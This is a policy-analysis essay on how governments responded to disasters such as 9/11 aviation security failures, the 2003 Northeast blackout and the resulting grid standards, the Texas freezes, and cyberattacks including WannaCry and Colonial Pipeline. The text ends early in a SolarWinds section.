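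GAO recommended that the FAA finish a single plan for improving the checkpoints and set separate targets for the two kinds of test. The FAA agreed to the plan but rejected the separate targets. The certification rule was already two years late and was still unfinished on 11 September 2001. FAA officials later blamed the delay on the White House budget office, which was worried about the cost.

In 1998 and 1999, the Transportation Department's inspector general sent staff to test security at eight major airports. They got past the checkpoints and into secure areas in 68 per cent of their attempts, and boarded aircraft 117 times. After some improvements, they still succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. The inspector general, Kenneth Mead, told senators after the attacks that his office had been reporting on aviation security for at least a decade (*Actions Needed to Improve Aviation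 Security*).

Better screeners might not have stopped the hijackers, though. The airlines' FAA-approved guidelines allowed knives with blades under four inches. In 1993, the FAA had rejected a ban on all knives because it would have caused too many false alarms and longer queues. The FAA's profiling system picked out all five hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon. Under the rules, this affected only their checked luggage, because the system's designers were thinking of bombers who would not board the plane themselves.

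The broadest warning came on 31 January 2001 in *Road Map for National Security* (2001), the report of the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, or Hart-Rudman Commission. It said that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years and that the government had no coherent structure to meet it. The commission proposed a cabinet-level homeland security agency that would combine FEMA with several others, as International Information Programs' *Executive Summary of U.S. Commission on National Security Report* (2001) describes. By September the proposal had not been adopted. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* counts the report among several early alarms that the country ignored. That is fair, but the forecast specified no method of attack and covered 25 years, so it would have given the FAA no particular reason to change cockpit doors or the list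 of banned items.

In the summer of 2001 the warnings became more urgent but hardly more specific. Intelligence agencies expected an attack, probably overseas. In July the FAA told airlines that it had no credible evidence of specific plans to attack American aviation, but encouraged them to be alert. It did not greatly strengthen its measures against hijacking, according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*. The FAA's head, Jane Garvey, was busy with delays and congestion, and Congress was working on a "passenger bill of rights". No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, and many officials took this as proof that the checkpoints worked.

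### The cockpit door

Before the attacks, FAA rules required cockpit doors to let people in and out quickly in an emergency, such as a crash that trapped the pilots. The doors also had to let air through if the cabin suddenly lost pressure, because the difference in pressure could otherwise damage the aircraft. These requirements made it harder to build what now looks like the obvious defence against hijackers, a locked door that nobody could break down. Since the 1960s, the rules had also required crews to keep the door closed and locked in flight, but crews did not always do so, and a single key opened the cockpits of every Boeing 757 and 767.

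The strongest argument against reinforced cockpit doors was that crews were taught to cooperate with hijackers. Under the FAA's "Common Strategy", which drew on scores of hijackings since the 1960s, the crew gave hijackers what they wanted, landed the plane and left the rest to the police or the army. In the FAA's experience, the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. When reinforced doors were proposed in early 2001, pilots objected. The chairman of their union's security committee said he would open the door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck, "even if you make a vault out of the door".

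He was probably right about the hijackings he had in mind. Keeping a hijacker out of the cockpit saves little and may get somebody killed if he wants a flight to Cuba, but if he intends to fly the plane into a building, the crew should keep the door shut whatever he does in the cabin. The value of the door therefore depended on what people believed hijackers wanted, and the lock was of little use until the crew's instructions changed as well. The 9/11 Commission Report lists hardened doors among the changes that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested, but also acknowledges that a stronger door would have made little difference under the Common Strategy. These statements can both be true, because a serious study would have questioned the strategy too.

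Cost was a smaller obstacle to reinforcing cockpit doors than it may seem. In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller put the cost of buying and installing a reinforced door at $30,000 to $50,000. They estimated a cost of $300 million to $500 million over ten years for the whole American fleet, or about $40 million a year, including the extra fuel to carry heavier doors. Airlines did resist spending on security in general, and one longtime FAA official described their approach to regulation as "decry, deny and delay".

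### Imagined, but by whom?

The 9/11 Commission divided the government's failures into four kinds, the first being a failure of imagination. The phrase caught on, and suggests that nobody had thought of using airliners as weapons. According to AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*, when critics asked about the doors, an FAA spokesperson defended the agency by saying that suicide hijackers weren't contemplated.

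The 9/11 Commission itself collected much evidence against this reading, and wrote that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999, FAA intelligence analysts listed a suicide hijacking among the main attacks al-Qaeda might attempt. They thought it unlikely because it would leave no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service had no clear answer to this scenario. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it because they thought it was unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

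This evidence suggests that people had imagined the danger but gave it a low priority. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks, and on 4 September 2001 Clarke was still asking the national security adviser whether the government thought al-Qaeda was "a big deal". But whether a danger gets money depends largely on how many people it is likely to kill, and people had thought of the method without grasping how many it could kill. Even Clarke, in the same note, asked his colleagues to picture the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans, not thousands.

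The commission's more useful criticism is that officials did not analyse the scenarios using the routine that American intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor for avoiding surprise attacks. In that routine, analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs that an attack is coming, look for those signs, and prepare a defence against the worst possibilities. Applying it to aircraft would soon have shown that terrorists lacked people who could fly a large jet and were willing to die, so flight training was a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported suspicious interest in flight schools. In August officials arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved oddly at a flight school in Minnesota, and the head of the CIA received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody had asked for this kind of information, so neither report caused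 alarm.

This argument looks stronger in hindsight, because the two reports would have been hard to pick out from what Clarke guessed were tens or hundreds of thousands of others. Still, the commission found little sign that anyone had regularly applied the routine to al-Qaeda, except for the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Assigning a few analysts to one scenario would also have taken few resources and no policy window.

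Imagination mattered for the cockpit door, because the case for securing it depended on taking suicide hijackers seriously, but the weak checkpoints were a failure of priority. Anyone who worried about ordinary hijackers or bombers already had a reason to want competent screeners, and auditors had said so publicly for more than twenty years. The 9/11 Commission concludes that "it is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor."

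### What passed through the window

President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), put government employees in charge of screening passengers, expanded the air marshals (armed officers who travel on flights), and told the FAA to strengthen cockpit doors. The FAA required temporary internal locks within 45 days while manufacturers designed the strengthened doors, according to Aero Corner, an aviation website. Its final rule followed in January 2002, four months after the attacks. The rule gave the operators of more than 6,000 aircraft until 9 April 2003, nineteen months after the attacks, to fit doors that could resist an intruder and limit the damage from shrapnel.

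The Homeland Security Act took longer. Bush at first preferred a small White House office to a new department, and he did not sign the Act until 25 November 2002, more than fourteen months after the attacks. It merged 22 agencies, including FEMA, into a department larger than the one the Hart-Rudman Commission had proposed.

Birkland studied the agenda after the attacks in *"The World Changed Today"* (2004) and found much more attention but few new ideas. The two Acts support his finding because, as with the Patriot Act, legislators drew on existing ideas. Congress had ordered better standards for screening companies in 1996. The air marshal programme had been far larger in the 1970s, before shrinking to 33 people who worked almost entirely on international flights. The doors and the department had both been proposed by early 2001.

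Government screening was also an existing idea, and GAO's position on it shifted after the attacks although its evidence had barely changed. For a June 2000 report, GAO visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where the government or the airport was responsible for screening and screeners generally had better pay and longer training. In a joint test, screeners from one of these countries had found more than twice as many objects as American screeners. GAO said it could not tell whether the foreign practices were the cause, and it did not recommend changing the American system. On 20 September 2001, the same GAO director described the same countries and test to a Senate committee, but this time he said Congress should reconsider whether airlines ought to be responsible for screening at all. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), the text of his testimony, also criticizes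 a "cycle of limited action" in which earlier tragedies had led to hearings and studies but little lasting resolve.

The main new idea was that a hijacker might want to die. Spreading it cost almost nothing and took less time than passing any law. The passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field instead of reaching Washington. Since then, hijackers have not been able to count on passengers and crew to cooperate.

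### Was the money well spent?

The response can be judged by its cost as well as its speed. Stewart and Mueller estimated each measure's cost per life saved and compared it with the $1 million to $10 million that American regulators usually accept.

They assumed that without the new measures an attack like that of 11 September would happen once every ten years and kill about 3,000 people, an average of 300 deaths a year. They credited half of the reduction in risk to measures that stop terrorists before boarding, such as better intelligence and screening. They divided the other half equally between reinforced doors, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, giving each about 16.7 per cent. They then cut the marshals' share to 1.67 per cent because marshals were on perhaps a tenth of flights.

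| Measure | Cost a year | Assumed share of the risk removed | Lives saved a year | Cost for each life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.7% | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | 5 | $180 million |

On these figures, the doors are well worth their cost and the marshals are far from it. The percentages are guesses, because nobody has measured how many attacks a door prevents. Marshals may also deter hijackers on flights that carry none, because a hijacker can't tell which flights those are. But the guesses would have to be very wrong to reverse the ranking. Marshals cost more than twenty times as much as doors, so they would need to prevent more than twenty times as many deaths to be equally good value. Even if the doors removed little more than 1 per cent of the risk, they would cost only $10 million for each life saved.

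The verdict on marshals is less certain than the ranking, because counting only lives leaves out the buildings, the grounded airlines and the wider economic damage. If an attack costs $200 billion in all and one happens every ten years, the average loss is $20 billion a year, and cutting that by 1.67 per cent would save about $333 million a year. The marshals still cost more than they save, but by a factor of less than three, and someone who believes they deter attacks could reasonably disagree with the verdict.

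The calculation omits a risk that cockpit doors create. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door, designed to keep attackers out, kept the captain from getting back in. One such crash doesn't outweigh the benefit if Stewart and Mueller's assumptions are anywhere near right, but it shows that hardening against one kind of attacker can help another.

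The same method gives a rough idea of how likely an attack had to seem before the doors were worth buying. If each life is worth $10 million, an attack that kills 3,000 people costs $30 billion, and doors that remove a sixth of the risk save $5 billion per expected attack. At $40 million a year, the doors pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is at least 0.8 per cent a year, or about one attack every 125 years. After the Air France hijacking and the arrests in the Philippines, an official could well have thought the danger was that high. The doors, with new instructions for crews, were probably worth having before 2001.

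The case for homeland security spending as a whole is much weaker. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart calculated that governments and businesses in the United States were spending about $75 billion a year more on it than before the attacks. They assumed that the extra spending removed 45 per cent of the risk, and estimated that a car bombing like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 would have cost $100 million if it had succeeded. On those figures, the extra spending would be justified only if 1,667 such attacks would otherwise happen each year, or more than four a day.

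That number is striking partly because it assumes a small attack. If each attack cost $200 billion, the same spending would break even at about one every fourteen months, which nobody seriously expected either. Critics reply that averages are the wrong measure, because a nuclear or biological attack could cost trillions and terrorists adapt in ways that can't be inferred from past attacks. This is a reasonable argument for spending on those particular dangers, but a much weaker one for a budget that also paid to guard places few terrorists were likely to attack. Terrorists who adapt may also move from a protected target to an unprotected one.

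Spending did not guarantee effective screening either. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests were probably harder than those of the 1980s, so the failure rates aren't comparable, but the result was poor after more than a decade of government screening.

The overspending fits Jones and Baumgartner's account of overcorrection after long neglect. After a disaster, lawmakers seem to adopt old proposals readily without carefully separating the good ones from the bad, since the same Act included both the $40 million doors and the $900 million marshals.

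## The 2003 Northeast blackout and mandatory grid standards

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history cut off power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Many of the mistakes behind it had also contributed to earlier blackouts. Two expert panels had called for binding grid rules in 1997, and the Senate had voted for them three times before the blackout. Congress took up the proposal again afterward, but the rules took almost two more years to become law.

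### A voluntary system

On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines carrying power towards Toronto. A relay automatically cuts off a line when it detects a fault or too much current, and the operators did not know the level at which this one would act. The power moved instantly to the other four lines, which disconnected one after another within 2.5 seconds. About 30 million people lost power for up to 13 hours, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States* (2004).

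Members of Congress responded with a bill to give a federal agency full authority over the grid's reliability. The bill failed, and in 1968 the industry set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) instead. NERC wrote rules for running the grid but could enforce them only through peer pressure. Cook, NERC's general counsel, told senators in *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook* (2001) that this had worked very well for more than thirty years. That was somewhat overstated, since a blackout in 1977 had left 9 million people in New York City without power for up to 26 hours. But it helped that utilities were then mostly local monopolies, which could pass the cost of reliability on to their customers and had little reason to cheat each other.

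In the 1990s, federal and state governments opened the industry to competition, and companies began sending large amounts of power over long distances on lines built mainly to serve local customers. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected the line beside it, and 2 million people across the West lost power. Much the same thing began to happen the next day, but an operator contained it by cutting off some customers around Boise. On 10 August, hot lines again sagged into untrimmed trees, and 7.5 million people lost power. For the previous hour, operators had not known that the grid was in danger. An automatic scheme that would have reduced the loss by about three-quarters was out of service.

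Both 1997 panels, one convened by NERC and the other by the Energy Department, recommended mandatory rules. They proposed that an independent industry body write and enforce the rules under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. After local outages in the summer of 1999, the U.S. Department of Energy (2000) repeated the advice and called voluntary compliance inadequate.

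Hardly anyone in the industry seems to have opposed mandatory standards. NERC's coalition included private and public utilities, state regulators and consumer advocates. The Senate passed a bill at the end of June 2000, but two Republican committee chairmen in the House were still arguing over the wording of a wider electricity bill (*Electricity legislation goes to US House*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2000). The Senate passed similar provisions twice more in general energy bills, the second time in July 2003, a few weeks before the blackout.

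Meanwhile, by 2001, Cook was reporting more frequent and more serious violations, and some companies had concluded that breaking the rules was cheaper than following them. They may well have been right, because a company that pushes too much power through its lines keeps the extra revenue, while most of the people who lose power in a large blackout are other companies' customers.

### How the blackout happened

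A power grid stores almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Operators can't choose which line the power takes. When one line fails, its load shifts at once to the others, which may overload and fail too. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or power station. After such a loss, NERC's rules gave them 30 minutes to get the grid ready to survive another.

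The trouble in 2003 began at MISO, the organisation that coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest. MISO used software to estimate the state of the network and test what would happen if something failed. At about 12:15 the software gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while he fixed the problem, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. The software did not work properly again until 16:04.

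At 13:31, a large power station near Cleveland shut down. The local utility, FirstEnergy, did not check what another failure would do, and did not routinely do so. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in its control room stalled. The main computer running it failed at 14:41, and the backup took over the same frozen program and failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff restarted the main machine and thought they had solved the problem, but they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators didn't know the alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean all was well. When a neighbouring utility rang to say a line had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report.

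FirstEnergy then lost three major lines in 36 minutes:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% |

The Task Force was firm that these lines failed because the trees were too tall, although people often blame overheated lines that sagged. Lines do sag as they heat up, and this probably contributed to the later failures, but the first line was carrying less than half its limit. Just before that line failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including that one, but afterwards it was no longer safe against the next. The second line failed about 26 minutes later, so even operators who knew what was happening and followed the 30-minute rule might have run out of time.

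The last possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about a fortieth of the demand the blackout eventually cut off. Nobody tried this, and by 15:46 it may already have been too late. Smaller lines failed under the extra load, and the last major path into northern Ohio from the east failed just before 16:06. Relays then disconnected lines and power stations across the region to protect them from damage. By about 16:12 the Northeast had split into separate electrical islands, many without power. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

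Operators find it hard to cut off customers on purpose for the same reason that politicians find it hard to prepare for disasters. The operator definitely causes a small blackout, and nobody sees the large one it prevents. The Task Force recommended protecting operators who do this from lawsuits and retaliation. The operator in Boise who cut off customers in 1996 had the advantage of having seen a large blackout the day before.

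The Task Force compared the causes with those of earlier outages, and found that most of them were familiar:

| Problem in 2003 | Earlier examples |
|---|---|
| Trees too close to major lines | July and August 1996 |
| Operators unaware that one more failure could be dangerous | August 1996 |
| No adequate automatic scheme to cut some demand and save the rest | August 1996, when an existing scheme was switched off |
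| Poor emergency training for operators | Several outages |
| Coordinators unable to see across regional boundaries | New |
| Failure of a utility's monitoring system, with no adequate backup | New |

Investigators had already recommended more careful tree-trimming, better displays for operators and more emergency training. But NERC had no effective way to track whether companies followed such recommendations, and a company that failed one of its audits did not have to fix the problem. NERC also had no standard for tree clearance. FirstEnergy trimmed the trees along its lines on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, so peer pressure was unlikely to make it do more. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", and places the responsibility on the organisations that should have kept trees and lines apart.

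### From the blackout to binding rules

The Task Force published 46 recommendations in April 2004. The first, which it called the most important single step for the United States, was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. Essentially the same advice had been given in 1997.

Many of the repairs were made without a law. Natural Resources Canada and U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (2004) reports that FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators had corrected the direct causes by the end of June 2004, with minor exceptions. NERC had audited 23 large grid organisations and started work on a standard for trees, and most operators had received five days of emergency training. Attention and embarrassment were apparently enough to produce repairs within a year. But the Alaskan tanker rules had also worked for a while, and nothing obliged the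 companies to keep this up. FM Link's *NERC highlights progress one year after August 14 blackout* (2004) quotes NERC's president, Michehl Gent, as saying the "bad news" is that NERC is still waiting for Congress.

The reliability rules were delayed because they were part of an enormous energy bill, not because Congress disagreed about the grid. The bill also covered clean air deadlines and the liability of companies that made MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted drinking water. *Blackout in the Northeast and Midwest* (2004), a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held six months after the blackout, records the dispute. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted to pass the reliability rules alone and complained that the wider bill was holding them "hostage". The committee's chairman, Pete Domenici, thought the country needed the whole bill. Keeping the bill together made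 some sense, since a popular measure can help unpopular ones pass, but it delayed the reliability rules, which nearly everyone wanted.

President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005, almost two years after the blackout. By then, negotiators had dropped the protection for MTBE producers. That concession and high energy prices probably explain the timing better than the blackout does. The blackout made the reliability rules very hard to oppose, but it didn't end the dispute over the rest of the bill.

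Gent also believed that the blackout would not have happened if Congress had passed the legislation when it was first proposed, in 1999. He was not neutral, because NERC stood to gain the new powers, but his claim is plausible. Investigators found seven violations of NERC's existing rules, and the threat of a fine might have prevented some of them. The timing would have been tight, though, because the first standards took 22 months to come into force after the 2005 Act. At that pace, a law signed in the summer of 2000 would have produced binding rules in the spring of 2002. Those rules might not have covered trees, because NERC began its tree standard only after the blackout.

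### What the rules require

The Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity. Section 215 requires FERC to certify one independent organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order the organisation to address a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself. An approved standard binds every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage grid in the contiguous United States, including publicly owned utilities that FERC mostly doesn't regulate. The organisation can fine violators, subject to FERC's review, and the Act allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

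FERC certified NERC for this role in July 2006. Two months later, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) still listed standards that NERC had to finish. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 NERC standards, which became enforceable on 18 June 2007, three years and ten months after the blackout. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay a $25 million fine.

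*Electric Utility Restructuring* (Abel, Parker and Stitt, 2005), a report for Congress, describes two basic ways to make a grid more reliable, which are building spare capacity and running the existing equipment better. Section 215 covers the second, and it expressly does not let FERC or NERC order new power stations or lines. Power companies also keep a large part in drafting and voting on the standards. They understand the equipment, but they are unlikely to hurry a standard that would cost them a lot.

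The first tree standard applied mainly to lines of 200 kilovolts and above. It required each owner to write a vegetation management programme, set minimum clearances and report outages caused by trees. A stricter version, in force since 2014, sets minimum distances for each voltage. An owner can be penalised for a violation if a tree comes closer than this, even if no outage follows. Owners must also inspect every line at least once a year and complete the trimming planned for that year.

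Annual inspection may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. FirstEnergy already flew over its lines twice a year, and its spring 2003 flights found fewer problems than those of the previous two years. It is hard to judge from the air how far a treetop is from the wire above it.

Since the standard took effect, owners have reported only a handful of outages in most years from trees growing into major lines. This is encouraging, but consistent national reporting began only after the blackout, so there is no good earlier figure for comparison. Outage counts are also a weak measure of the danger, because the three Ohio lines that failed on 14 August 2003 had no known tree-caused outages of any length in 2001, 2002 or the first part of 2003. The better evidence is that no tree has since started a blackout on anything like that scale.

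Operators' ability to monitor the grid seems to have improved less. In September 2011, a technician's mistake in Arizona set off a blackout that reached San Diego and cut power to 2.7 million customers. Federal investigators again found that operators had not seen how trouble in neighbouring systems could affect their own.

### The Texas freezes

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). On 2 February 2011, severe cold froze instruments and equipment at power stations across the state, and ERCOT had to cut 4,000 megawatts of demand. The cuts rotated among about 3.2 million customers, most of whom lost power for fairly short periods.

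FERC and NERC investigated the 2011 freeze and reported in August that a similar one had caused similar failures in 1989. State regulators had then recommended protecting power stations against cold, but the recommendations were voluntary and companies gradually stopped following them. Many of the stations that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011. The investigators recommended insulation, heating for exposed pipes and instruments, and regular maintenance before winter, and suggested that states consider requiring winter plans by law. Texas began collecting companies' emergency plans and reporting on them, and NERC issued guidance, but neither set a binding minimum level of protection.

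In February 2021, a longer and colder storm struck. ERCOT cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts, five times as much as in 2011. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and because ERCOT could not rotate the cuts properly, some spent days without it in freezing homes. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold, and estimates based on excess deaths are much higher. The grid came within minutes of a complete collapse that could have taken weeks to repair. FERC and NERC found that freezing had caused about 44 per cent of the failures at power stations, and that fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, had caused another 31 per cent. About four-fifths of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures that the owners had said their stations could withstand.

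This time Texas acted quickly. In June 2021 the governor signed a law requiring winter protection for power stations and important gas facilities, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The first binding rule for power stations followed in October, and the rule for gas facilities in August 2022. Federal standards took longer. FERC approved the first cold-weather requirements in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. The 2021 disaster was only part of the reason for them, because NERC had started drafting them earlier, after a January 2018 freeze in which operators in the south-central states narrowly avoided ordering blackouts.

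The rules had an early test in December 2022, when another severe freeze crossed much of the country. Utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to cut power to customers, but ERCOT did not. The cold in Texas was shorter and milder than in 2021, so this is only modest evidence that the protection worked.

### Why 2003 was enough and 2011 was not

The contrast depends partly on when the count starts. Binding grid rules followed one blackout counting from 2003, but at least four counting from 1965, while Texas needed three freezes before it adopted such rules. Both histories fit O'Donovan's point about repeated failures opening policy windows, but that doesn't fully explain why the 2011 freeze, itself a repeat, led to so little.

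A lack of legal authority does not explain why no winter standard was written in 2011. Texas is largely independent of federal electricity regulation, but section 215 applies to its grid, so FERC could have ordered NERC to write one. The state could also have passed its own law. In this respect, reformers were better placed than in 2003, when they needed an act of Congress.

Advocates of winter protection for power stations had no finished proposal, whereas in 2003 the Senate had already passed a bill and a broad coalition supported it. The utilities had a selfish reason to support that bill, because a company that trims its trees can still lose power when a distant neighbour doesn't. Winter protection had no such coalition. It would have cost individual power station owners money, and in Texas they had no guarantee of recovering it from customers.

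Owners of Texas power stations could sensibly decide against insulation that was well worth having for the state as a whole. Regulators had a reasonable argument for leaving the decision to them. The state lets wholesale prices rise very high when power is scarce, so a station that keeps running in a freeze can earn a great deal, and its owner should be willing to pay for insulation. But such freezes come perhaps once a decade, and even a well-insulated station earns nothing if its gas supply freezes. The owner also doesn't bear most of the harm when the power fails.

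The amount of harm also differed, and was probably the more important factor. The August 1996 blackout led to expert panels and then a bill with wide support, but it was over within nine hours and no law followed. In 2021, Texas had old recommendations but no long-pending bill, and it passed a law within four months of a disaster that killed hundreds of people. A ready proposal must have helped in 2003, when Congress was slow even with one. But the short, rotating power cuts of 2011 gave Texans much less reason to demand action and made it easy to believe that the emergency procedures had worked.

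## Major cyberattacks and the rules that followed them

In May 2021 a cyberattack led an American company to shut a fuel pipeline for five days, and within three weeks the pipeline industry had its first binding cybersecurity rules. Four years earlier, hackers had stolen the personal details of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Congress's main response was to let people freeze their credit records for free. The theft affected far more people than the pipeline shutdown did, but few of them noticed any effects.

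As with the Texas freezes, harm that people could feel seems to have mattered a lot. There have been enough cyberattacks to test this explanation against others, such as whether an agency already had the power to act.

### WannaCry

On Friday 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking files and displaying a ransom demand. It hit England's public health service, the NHS, especially hard, although the NHS was not a specific target. Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier.

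*Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, lists the warnings that came before the attack. In 2014 the government told NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services, to make "robust plans" to stop using Windows XP, an operating system for which Microsoft was ending support. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that a cyberattack could cut doctors off from patient records. The Department of Health published its formal response a year later, after WannaCry had done so. In March and April 2017 NHS Digital, the service's IT agency, sent alerts asking trusts to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that WannaCry later exploited.

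These warnings described the weakness and the remedy, but nobody could enforce them. NHS Digital had assessed security at 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed, but it couldn't order a trust to do anything. The department had no formal way to check which trusts had followed its advice. WannaCry even infected two trusts that had already suffered smaller attacks. One in Lincolnshire had to cancel 2,800 appointments because of an attack in October 2016, and Barts in London was attacked in January 2017.

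WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts. It locked 34 of them out of devices, while others shut down their systems as a precaution or lost access to records shared with an infected trust. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,500 appointments, and five had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No trust reported harm to a patient. The damage would have been greater if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the software that evening. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the NHS had been lucky, according to Wired-Gov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018).

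The first reform came within hours, when NHS England told every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the fix or dealt with the infection. No such check had existed that morning. It needed no new law and hardly any money, so cost does not explain the earlier failure to check.

Larger sums followed, starting with £21 million for local security, which the government had raised to £61 million by the end of the financial year. It then agreed another £150 million over three years, and planned to spend more than £250 million nationally by 2021. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost of the attack at £92 million, with £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT work. The IT figure is based almost entirely on assumptions about how much help each trust needed. If £92 million is roughly right, the defences had to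 prevent nearly three attacks of this size to pay for themselves. That seems a reasonable bet, because the estimate excludes patients' distress and the next attack might not have had an off switch.

In May 2018, almost exactly a year after the attack, the department also gained legal powers to demand information from trusts and fine them for poor security. These powers came from a European Union directive adopted in July 2016, ten months before WannaCry, so the attack did not cause them. The European Commission had proposed the directive in 2013, though not in response to any single disaster.

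The powers seem to have helped. In 2019 NHS Digital issued two alerts about severe weaknesses. Trusts took 18 weeks to deal with the first. They dealt with the second in three weeks, after officials had worked out a procedure that included legal notices to trusts that didn't reply. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2019) presents this as a success, and three weeks would have been fast enough to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry. But the first alert came two years after the attack, and trusts still took about twice as long to deal with it as the NHS had had between Microsoft's fix and WannaCry.

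Other evidence is mixed too. ITPro's *All 200 NHS trusts fail latest cybersecurity standards* reports that every trust tested after the attack fell short. The health minister Markham (2023) later told Parliament that the sector was much better protected than in 2017, but his claim covered only untargeted attacks. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the 2018 regulations to critical suppliers.

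### Colonial Pipeline

TSA, the agency that screens air passengers, also oversees the security of American pipelines. Its founding law let it write binding rules, and a 2007 law told it to regulate pipeline security if it thought regulation appropriate. Instead, it issued voluntary guidelines in 2011. The industry argued that companies were already protecting themselves and that rules were unnecessary.

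TSA had few people to check whether this was true. According to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*, the agency's pipeline branch had one full-time post in 2014 and six in the 2018 fiscal year, for more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline nationwide. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (December 2018) found that TSA had no process for deciding when to update the guidelines and that its risk assessment method was out of date. Between that audit and a second in 2019, GAO made 15 recommendations. TSA accepted them all and had dealt with 12 by June 2021. The audits led to improvements, but mostly in a voluntary programme.

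On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, learned that criminals had attacked its business computers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and in the first days investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached its control systems. Petrol ran short across the Southeast, and panic buying made the shortage worse.

TSA announced its first binding directive on 27 May, effective the next day. Companies had to report attacks, compare their defences with the guidelines and tell the government about any gaps. Hogan Lovells' *DHS announces cybersecurity obligations for pipeline companies*, a law firm's note to clients, describes these as the industry's first mandatory cybersecurity requirements, but they mainly required companies to report. A company could meet the guidelines and still be poorly defended, because they left out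 key protections, as Gordon (2021) pointed out in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO's testimony to the Senate that July.

A second directive, on 20 July, required specific protections, a plan to keep operating after an attack and a yearly review of each company's system design. Enforceable reporting rules thus came three weeks after the attack, and enforceable protection rules came about ten and a half weeks after it. After the 2003 blackout, enforceable grid standards took almost four years.

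TSA could move this fast because it may issue security directives in an emergency without first consulting the public. The speed had drawbacks. Companies complained that the second directive was too rigid, and in 2022 TSA rewrote it to specify the required results and give companies more choice in how to achieve them. The directives also expire, so officials have to keep renewing them. TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, according to GAO, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in June 2026, five years after the attack.

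### SolarWinds and the reporting law

Congress was already worried about a different attack, known as SolarWinds after a software supplier. In December 2020 a security company disclosed that spies had broken into its network, although no law required it to tell the government. Investigators soon traced the breach to a wider operation in which Russian intelligence had spent months inside the networks of at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

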